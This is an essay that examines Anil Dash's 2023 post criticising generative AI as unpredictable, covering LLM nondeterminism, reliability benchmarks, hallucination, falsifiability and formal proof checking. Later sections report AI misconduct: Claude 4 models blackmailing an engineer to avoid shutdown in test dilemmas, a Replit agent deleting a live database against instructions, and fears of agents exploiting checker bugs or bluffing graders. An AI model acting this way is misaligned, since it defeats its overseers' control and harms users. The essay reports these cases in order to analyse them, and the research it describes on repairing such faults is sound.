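# Anil Dash's "Today's AI is unreasonable" and his case for technology people can reason about

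## Anil Dash and the argument of his June 2023 post

On 8 June 2023 the New York technologist and blogger Anil Dash published a short post, *Today's AI is unreasonable*. He argued that people must be able to work out how a system will behave before they build on it, and that the makers of generative AI had abandoned this basic requirement of engineering. He also made the political argument that unpredictable systems suit those who exploit the vulnerable. He ended by urging technologists to demand consistent behaviour and be ready to walk away.

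Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt, usually a typed question or instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about six months before Dash wrote, run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given a prompt, the model estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance is involved, and *Limiting AI's imagination* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that a higher temperature makes the response more random and diverse.

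Dash wrote as an insider of the tech industry. He started blogging in 1999, when perhaps 50 or 100 blogs existed and he thought he had come too late, as he recalled in a November 2016 radio interview, On Being's *Tech's Moral Reckoning*. He helped to build some of the early blogging tools and later became chief executive of Glitch, an online community for programmers that the internet company Fastly bought in 2022. Under him, according to his site's biography, *About Anil Dash*, Glitch became the first tech startup to recognise its workers' union voluntarily. The podcast Revolution.Social introduced him in 2026 as an advocate for ethical tech and a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that defends digital privacy and expression. In an attack on the largest venture capital firms, Dash (2026) mentions that he has raised tens of millions of dollars from such investors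 for his own startups.

### What he had argued before

In January 2016 Dash began "Toward Humane Tech", a series of posts in which he urged the people who build technology to look honestly at what their industry was becoming. By March he was comparing its leaders to the oil and steel barons, whom the public admired as innovators and job creators until their abuses brought a backlash.

The fullest statement, *How do we reform tech?* (Dash, 2016), came in October and gave three reasons for reform. Most big tech companies shut out women and people of colour. New startups made many people's livelihoods less secure, often by entering markets through illegal or unethical methods. And the companies gathered so much personal data that corporate surveillance had become as objectionable as government surveillance. Dash's more general complaint was that people have no way to appeal when tech companies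 make decisions that affect their lives. He expected little from new laws in the short run, because most lawmakers did not understand the technology, and little from boycotts, because a few platforms had become almost impossible to refuse. He put his hope in loose networks of individuals, including people who worked inside the companies. He warned that the biggest threat to the sector's long-term health was the backlash its own worst excesses could cause.

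Dash's second idea from those years, that technology is never neutral because its makers' values go into its design, matters more for the 2023 post. He gave an example from his own work in the On Being interview. When his team enlarged the box in which bloggers typed, the posts on Gawker and the Huffington Post got longer, though nobody on the team had intended that. Dash (2018) put the principle first in his list, *12 Things Everyone Should Understand About Tech*. He argued that software that encourages people to take square photographs, or to keep a live microphone in the living room, changes their habits according to its makers' priorities. He added that most people in tech sincerely want to do good, but that this does not absolve them of the consequences.

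The typing-box story shows that a small design decision can change what thousands of people do. It is weaker evidence that the change expresses anybody's values, since by Dash's account the size of the box was close to arbitrary. His principle covers both deliberate priorities and unexamined side effects, which call for different kinds of blame.

In *The new robber barons aren't ready for the fight*, from November 2026, Dash revisited his 2016 warnings and wrote, "I failed." He had wanted the industry to reform itself before the public turned on it, but the abuses continued, and he now expects an extreme backlash. He believes his forecast was right but says he takes no pleasure in it. He thinks the reforms he asked for in 2016 are more urgent now, but no more radical.

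### The argument of the post

The 2023 post runs as continuous prose, some of it angry. Its reasoning comes down to five premises and a demand:

1. Technology that others build on must be "reason-able". Its behaviour must be consistent enough that people can predict it and rely on it, which is what engineers already assume when they write internet standards or hunt for bugs.
2. Generative AI answers the same input differently from one time to the next. The changes may be minor or major, and they happen "for unknown and unknowable reasons".
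3. The output is bullshit by design: the systems produce what sounds plausible, whether or not it is true.
4. Nobody can therefore make a falsifiable claim about such a system (a claim that some possible observation would show to be wrong), and nobody can debug it by reasoning from the fault back to the cause.
5. A system of this kind serves powerful people who exploit the vulnerable.

Dash then makes his demand: "we need systems we can reason about." He argues that people who do not get them should set firm boundaries, refuse to debate and be ready to leave.

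These premises are of different kinds. The first, that engineers should be able to predict what a system will do, is a standard that someone could accept for some uses and reject for others. Whether answers vary and whether anyone can find out why are questions of fact. The claim about exploitation concerns companies and their owners, so no experiment on a chatbot would settle it. A reader can accept that LLMs are erratic and still deny that this serves anyone's interests.

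Inconsistency and bullshit are also separate faults. A program that gave the same invented answer every time would be consistent but still worthless as a source of facts. An honest expert may explain the same thing in different words each time. Dash joins the two faults by saying that these systems do not even produce *consistent* bullshit. He then explains why users overlook this. Under the programmers' rule of "garbage in, garbage out", bad input predictably gives bad output. A chatbot given a garbled request may return something as polished as its answer to a sensible one. Dash says enthusiasts see that the form of the answers is always the same and assume the content is equally consistent.

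Dash grants that bullshit can be useful and even accidentally correct, and he accepts that correctness doesn't matter in some domains. His complaint is strongest against AI as a foundation, where people are expected to rebuild "entire other industries or ecosystems" around it. Somebody who asks a chatbot for ten possible boat names loses nothing if the list differs on a second try. The post is about cases like a hospital routing patient records through the same model, where such inconsistency matters. The title also limits the criticism to *today's* AI, and Dash doesn't claim that no AI could ever be reason-able.

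Dash moves from an engineering criticism to a political one by relying on an older idea about values. "Technologies are created by people," he writes, "and systems reflect the values of their creators." This lets him treat an unpredictable machine as something like a capricious person rather than just a poor machine, and he likens its behavior to the way abusers keep their victims off balance. The word "unreasonable" helps him connect the two criticisms, since it can describe both a system that nobody can reason about and a boss who keeps changing the rules.

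This is the weakest part of the argument. LLM answers vary partly because designers build chance into the choice of words, which may be more like the typing box than a strategy of control. Dash could reply that if a company profits from a product its users can neither predict nor question, those users are in a weak position whatever the designers intended. That is a good reply, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the post's description of such a system as "merely a tool for manipulation."

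The advice to walk away seems slightly at odds with what he wrote about boycotts in 2016. The difference may be due to his audience. In 2016 he had in mind ordinary people who could hardly give up the platform where their relatives posted photographs, whereas in 2023 he was addressing technologists and those who work with them, who still had some choice about what to build on. By early 2026 he was again doubtful about abstention for the general public. In *Talking through the tech reckoning*, Dash (2026) thought that trying to stop regular people from using LLMs at all would be neither effective nor successful.

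The post does not discuss existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future. Dash blames investors and executives, and the harm he describes does not require AI more capable than the chatbots of 2023. The post never uses the word "accountable", but it implies a demand for accountability, because people who cannot tell why a system did something have little basis for holding its makers responsible. Dash makes the demand explicitly elsewhere. He complained in 2016 that nobody could appeal the companies' decisions, and in 2018 he called the "lack of systems of accountability" one of the biggest challenges facing tech. In his later proposals, beginning with *What Would "Good" AI Look Like?* (Dash, 2025), he asks for AI under less institutional control.

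### The comparison with Web3

Early in the post, Dash says that the giant tech companies and the startups backed by the most powerful venture firms are building "another 'Web3'-style froth bubble". Web3 was investors' name for a new internet they promoted around 2021. Peter Kafka of the news site Recode, quoted on the blog Jabberwocking, called it at its core "a rebranding of crypto and blockchain". A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep synchronized without a central authority.

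The promoters promised to free the web from a few dominant companies. In November 2022 the critic Molly White pointed out that one of the loudest promoters, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, stood to gain financially. It had invested in Facebook and Instagram, two of the companies it now decried, and had led several funding rounds for OpenSea, a marketplace with an outsized share of trading in NFTs (non-fungible tokens, blockchain entries that record ownership of a digital item).

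In May 2014, at an event that paired artists with technologists, Dash worked with the artist Kevin McCoy on one of the first versions of what became the NFT. In his 2021 essay *NFTs Weren't Supposed to End Like This*, he wrote that they had wanted artists to earn some money and keep control of their work, but that tech-world opportunism had struck again. The same month, in *Not For Tourists*, Dash (2021) advised people simply to pay artists directly. Yet he did not think NFTs would go away. "The ship has sailed," he told the radio host Brooke Gladstone in WNYC Studios' *A Tech Pioneer Reckons With the NFT Craze He Helped Create*, and the remaining task was to make the technology good for artists and less destructive for everyone else.

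That history explains why the comparison with Web3 came readily to Dash, but it is less rigorous than the rest of his post. He says investors have "again" abandoned reason, but a blockchain is about as repeatable as software gets, since every computer that keeps a copy of the record must arrive at the same result. Web3 therefore cannot have failed his engineering test in the way that LLMs do. The two booms are alike in the conduct of investors, who poured in money and promised to rebuild whole industries before anyone had shown that the underlying technology could support it.

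The comparison has not held up well on public demand. In September 2025, Dash said in a remark that Willison (2025) reposted that LLM apps were at the top of virtually every app store nearly every day because individual people were choosing to download them. He attributed much of AI's spread to companies bundling it into products by default, but he no longer described it as something that only investors wanted. Its popularity does not rule out a bubble, since investors can overpay for a technology that people use every day.

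### Reception

The responses on other personal blogs were brief and came from people already inclined to agree. Tim Boucher quoted the post at length and approved of what it said about basic design and engineering principles. The Icelandic web developer Baldur Bjarnason called it correct in a note the following year but said he still fundamentally distrusted Dash's judgement because of an earlier thread. By his summary, Dash had treated Web3 there as terrible but too big to fail. In December 2021, Bjarnason (2021) had suspected that Dash was using the thread to prepare for Glitch to move into Web3.

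## Predictability: can people reason about a system whose answers vary?

The post supports its first premise with four examples from engineering practice: the saying "garbage in, garbage out", Postel's law, the defined vocabulary of internet standards, and the habit of reproducing a bug before fixing it. Dash treats all four as instances of one principle, that a system should be "reason-able". But they make different assumptions, and only reproducing a bug depends on getting the same output every time.

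"Garbage in, garbage out" depends on people being able to trace a bad result to a bad input. When a payroll program prints a negative salary, the clerk looks for a mistyped figure. When a chatbot gives a polished reply to a garbled request, nothing in the reply shows the user that the request was garbled.

Internet standards allow some variation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes them, defined words such as MUST and SHOULD in a 1997 document, RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a programmer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. Two mail servers can therefore follow the same standard and behave differently, but the people who connect them know in advance where they may differ. People could likewise reason about a system whose answers varied within known limits.

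Postel's law, named after the internet pioneer Jon Postel, tells programmers to tolerate sloppy messages from other programs but send only strictly correct ones. It is an awkward example because engineers have turned against the first half. In the same month as Dash's post, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) wrote in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that tolerating unexpected input is "no longer considered best practice in all scenarios". The rule suited the early internet, when specifications were rough and getting things to connect mattered most. But if programs silently accept faulty messages, nobody fixes the faults, and later programs have to work around them. For instance, some widely used servers for encrypted connections closed the connection whenever the opening message ended with an empty optional field, so everyone who wrote software to connect to them had to know about the bug and arrange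 the message differently.

This criticism supports Dash's case more than the law does. A chatbot accepts almost any input, the kind of tolerance that Thomson and Schinazi think conceals problems, and it isn't strict about what it sends back.

Debugging is the part of Dash's argument that depends on exact repetition. A programmer who can trigger a fault at will can change one thing at a time and see whether the fault goes away. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, which programmers dread because they can't trigger them at will.

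### Repeatable, predictable and correct

A system is repeatable if the same input gives the same output every time. It is predictable if a person can say in advance how it will behave, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Neither property makes it correct. A stopped clock is repeatable, but it shows the wrong time at all but two moments of the day. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but in 600 throws the number of sixes will fall between 80 and 120 more than 95% of the time, which is predictable enough for a casino to plan its budget.

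Software can also be repeatable but unpredictable. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one comma gives a new fingerprint with no visible relation to the old one. The only way to find the new fingerprint is to run the function.

Dash's word "reason-able" covers both repeatability and predictability. His complaint that a prompt can get different answers on different tries is about repeatability. People who build one system on top of another mostly need predictability, because their users will keep typing things no tester thought of.

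### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. Suppose a model has to continue the words "Take the tablet with" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "water", 0.3 to "food" and 0.1 to "milk". The software adjusts these probabilities according to a temperature setting, then uses the adjusted probabilities to pick a word at random. To adjust them, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

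| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 (unchanged) | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| food | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| milk | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Two runs would agree on this word about 46% of the time at temperature 1 and 65% at temperature 0.5. Most words in an answer are more predictable than this one. But since each word affects the ones after it, one early difference can make two answers diverge.

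Computers usually generate the "random" numbers for such a draw by a fixed procedure from a starting number called a seed, so an operator who records the seed can repeat the draw.

At temperature 0, the software stops choosing words at random and always takes the most likely one. Its answers should then be identical, but in practice they often differ. Many programmers blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a varying order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the main cause to something else. When Horace He repeated the same large multiplication on one GPU, the results matched to the last digit.

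The trouble begins because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server that runs an LLM handles many users' requests in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The low-level routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly shifts the scores of the candidate words. If two words are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, so a person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

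To test this, He gave a large open-weight model from the Qwen family (one whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are published) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model handles one at a time. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, but the text that followed differed.

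He then rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 answers in a trial with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs, within weeks. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter the answers. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows.

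Dash was right that the same input can bring different responses, and a person using a chatbot on a company's website usually can't switch the variation off. But he was wrong to call the reasons unknowable. Engineers know the causes and can remove them if they control the machines and accept slower answers. On a more generous reading, he meant that we can't know why the model favours one word over another, which fixing rounding errors wouldn't explain.

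Making an LLM repeatable also gives Dash little of what he wanted. The same words will get the same answer, but someone who has seen that answer still cannot be sure what answer a reworded question will get. This is much less of a problem with LLMs than with hash functions, since most rewordings get much the same reply, but people have to measure how far that holds.

### How consistent the models were in 2026

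*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. Under the strict score, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

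The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Under the strict score, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. Yet the top five could solve every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the ability but applied it inconsistently.

Several details make the result less damning. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% figure doesn't show how well leading models answer easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so accuracy is probably higher for people who only send text. The people who checked the questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal,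 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its errors were random, it would have got 16 in a row right about 70% of the time, but it did so for 92.4% of families. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of questions, and a user who knew which kinds of question those were could trust it much more on the rest.

Consistency is harder for agents, programs in which an LLM carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. Their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always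 succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

The agents did poorly by this measure, and large models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do a task. The agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in ability.

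That conclusion looks too pessimistic for some newer models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each, and uses their success rates to estimate each agent's chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single attempts, but its estimated chance of 20 straight successes, averaged over the tasks, was only 12%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts, but its estimated chance of 20 in a row was 47%, because most of its successes came on tasks it could do dependably. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, was less consistent than Astra. It completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 in a row was 18%.

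A benchmark average can hide this difference. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most erratic results on individual tasks but the steadiest overall score, because its good and bad runs cancelled out. A steady average might satisfy a company that farms out thousands of small jobs, but it doesn't help someone who has only one.

Measurements of consistency can themselves vary from one round of tests to the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time. It also tested one model repeatedly in two rounds with the same settings. Results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from that set in the other. That difference is larger than chance selection of the 50 tasks would explain.

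### Can engineers put a limit on the error?

One reply to Dash is that engineers have relied on randomness and unreliable parts for decades. Cryptographic software often checks whether a large number is prime with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen values. A single round wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 20 independent rounds pass one less than once in a trillion times. The internet, which Dash holds up as a system people can reason about, runs on networks that lose data all the time. The receiving computer acknowledges what arrives, and the sender transmits the rest again.

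The reply refutes any version of Dash's argument that demands identical output, but it is a weaker defense of LLMs. The prime test has a proven limit on its chance of error for every number anyone might enter, and repeated rounds reduce that chance. A 98% benchmark score is an average over the questions somebody chose to include, so it sets no limit on the chance of error for the next question.

An agent that succeeds on 98% of single steps can still fail often on long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, the agent completes it with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 96% a step, the figure drops to 44%. This supports the warning by Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, that a model with such scores can fail most of its longer tasks. To finish 20 steps 99% of the time, an agent would need to succeed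 on about 99.95% of single steps.

If a check catches every failed step and the agent gets one more independent try, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.04%, and all 20 steps succeed about 99% of the time instead of 67%. Engineers use the same method to build reliable networks from unreliable ones. It requires a check that works, which only some tasks offer, and second attempts that don't repeat the first mistake. The bunching of errors in the 2026 tests suggests that second attempts often will repeat it. If an agent fails a particular kind of step nearly every time, retrying gains almost nothing, but a job that avoids such steps may succeed far more than 67% of the time.

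So it matters a great deal whether users can tell beforehand which steps will fail. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Newer models' average confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did. But on the general research tasks, the newer models' ratings were no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the most recent models they were worse.

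The severity of a failure matters too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, a difference that doesn't show up in a success rate. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents like Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against instructions in an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite. They would require more reliability from agents that act more independently. By that standard, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks could still help a person who reviews its work, but shouldn't be left to run alone. Dash's first premise is persuasive for systems that run unattended, but too strict for assistants whose work a person checks.

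## Bullshit and falsifiability: can AI output be tested and debugged?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a precise meaning in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true or false, so bullshit can be true. He hides his purpose. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the key line: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, a student who writes an exam answer about a book he never opened pretends to report what he read, when he is only trying to get marks.

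Dash uses "bullshit" more loosely than Frankfurt, whom he does not mention. He applies the word to the text itself and grades the bullshit by quality. On Frankfurt's definition, the same words could be bullshit from one person and an honest statement from another, so nobody can identify bullshit just by reading. Anyone who calls chatbot output bullshit in Frankfurt's sense has to say which is indifferent to the truth, the program, the company that sells it or the person who pastes in the answer.

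The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater took up that question in the 2024 paper that gave the Language Log post its title. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, produced without concern for the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also aims to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whatever one believes about machine minds. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. They acknowledged that a rock doesn't care about the truth either, but ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions.

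They argued more cautiously for hard bullshit. They noted that developers refine a model in a process rather like artificial selection, and that many philosophers think selection can give a thing a function. They argued that ChatGPT's function is to pass for a normal partner in conversation, which misleads people about what they are dealing with. They also rejected "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false answers, because a program that perceives nothing cannot misperceive and because the same process produces its true and false answers.

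Their point about selection also suggests a reply. Once a model can imitate text, developers train it further to remove common misconceptions, and they compare versions by their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. If selection gives a program its function, getting those answers right is part of the function, and "indifferent to the truth" no longer describes the model well. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could respond that this process selects for whatever the graders reward, which may not be the truth.

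### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain false answers without relying on intentions. They keep the word "hallucination" and use it to mean a plausible falsehood. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They trace the problem first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Their argument compares writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that writes can also serve as a judge: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Let m be the share of statements this judge gets wrong, on a half-and-half mix of true ones and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that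 the model's own rate of false statements is at least

2m − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small. V/E is small for something like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model's error rate is then at least about twice the judge's.

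A model makes few mistakes where a pattern separates true from false, as in spelling, and many where there is no pattern. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from their name. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, even if every sentence in that text is true. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The result builds on Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen only once helps estimate how much remains unseen. A birdwatcher who has seen many species exactly once, for example, can expect to find many new ones in the same wood.

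Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

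They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, so "I don't know" is the better choice.

This explanation partly supports Dash's view that the bullshit is there by design. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams, though such students also know many of the answers. No developer set out to produce falsehoods, but developers and testers have rewarded confident guessing, and they could stop. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and it suits the company to share the blame with the people who write benchmarks, but OpenAI still decides what to reward in its own training.

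### Garbage in, polish out

Dash also claims that a chatbot gives "the same quality bullshit" whether its input is garbage or not. He is close to right if quality means polish, but the evidence is against him if it means accuracy. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, as Kalai and colleagues note, but they often fail on people the training text hardly mentions. Kalai and colleagues also list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of hallucination, because errors in the training text tend to reappear in the answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that the wording of a request matters too, at least for the agents they tested.

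Dash's practical complaint holds for users who can't check an answer, because they see only its polish. But his claim about quality is falsifiable, which is a problem for his next premise, that falsifiable assertions about this kind of system are "impossible". Anyone could test the claim by giving a chatbot clear and garbled versions of the same 300 questions and counting the errors in each set. If the garbled versions produced more errors, Dash would be wrong.

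### Claims that a test can refute

People can make claims about an AI system that evidence could refute, even though they often can't predict a particular answer. Similarly, doctors can't say which patients a drug will help, but a trial can show that the drug doesn't work as well as its maker promised.

Suppose a company claims that its assistant answers 95% of customers' billing questions correctly. An auditor picks 300 real customer questions at random, and the assistant gets 30 wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. The standard error, which measures how much this result would vary by chance between samples, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 86.6% to 93.4%, which excludes the company's figure. If the claim were true, the auditor would expect about 15 errors, and would see 30 or more in fewer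 than one audit in 3,000.

Randomness in the model's choice of words doesn't invalidate this calculation, just as chance doesn't invalidate an opinion poll. But the auditor needs a fair sample of real questions and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the result goes out of date when the company changes the model.

Plenty of marketing does deserve Dash's criticism. "Answers you can trust" specifies neither an accuracy rate nor a set of questions, so no result could contradict it. But a single invented fact would refute a promise that a product never hallucinates. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends on what the company is willing to commit to. Even a precise and honest accuracy rate doesn't show a customer whether her own answer is wrong.

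### An unpredictable writer with a strict checker

For some tasks, a checking program can settle whether each answer is right. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, and two days later KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) remarked that nobody yet understood it.

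Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows by the rules, whether a careful mathematician or an erratic chatbot wrote it.

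The developers and users of Lean certified the proof the next day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a variant of it, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that he ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. So an LLM also helped with the checking, but fixed programs produced the verdicts.

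Those programs can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and rival checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof, though Breitner had never seen one try unless somebody asked it to. He built a new checker, con-leche, which accepted Alpöge's proof. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

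The case shows that people can build on unpredictable output. But mathematicians could rely on this output only because the checker was predictable, and the checker is the kind of system Dash asks for, one that people can reason about. His demand makes more sense for the AI and checker together than for each part separately.

A proof checker also verifies only the statement it is given. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it has no valid proof. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass the check without proving the intended theorem.

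Buzzard also looked at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that the papers came with checked code could easily assume that every main theorem had been checked.

Automated software tests can also reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had examined in an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, did this. Kalai and colleagues warn that when one LLM grades another's answers, as happens in several benchmarks, the grader may accept a bluff.

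Most work has no such checker anyway. A program can confirm that a summary of a patient's notes is under 200 words, but not that it mentions a serious allergy. A nurse can check by reading the notes, but that uses up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

### Repairing a model

A programmer fixes a fault in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them. An LLM's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and developers can rarely identify the ones that caused a fault, so they usually change the training and test again. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic repaired one fault this way. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes chosen serious wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

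Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled on a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools such as email. They suspected that it then drew on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude.

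The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations like the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three kinds of scenario. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

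Training on examples like the test improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, which put the models in other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit score of the experimental models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, a problem that the original test alone would not have revealed.

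Broader training material also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

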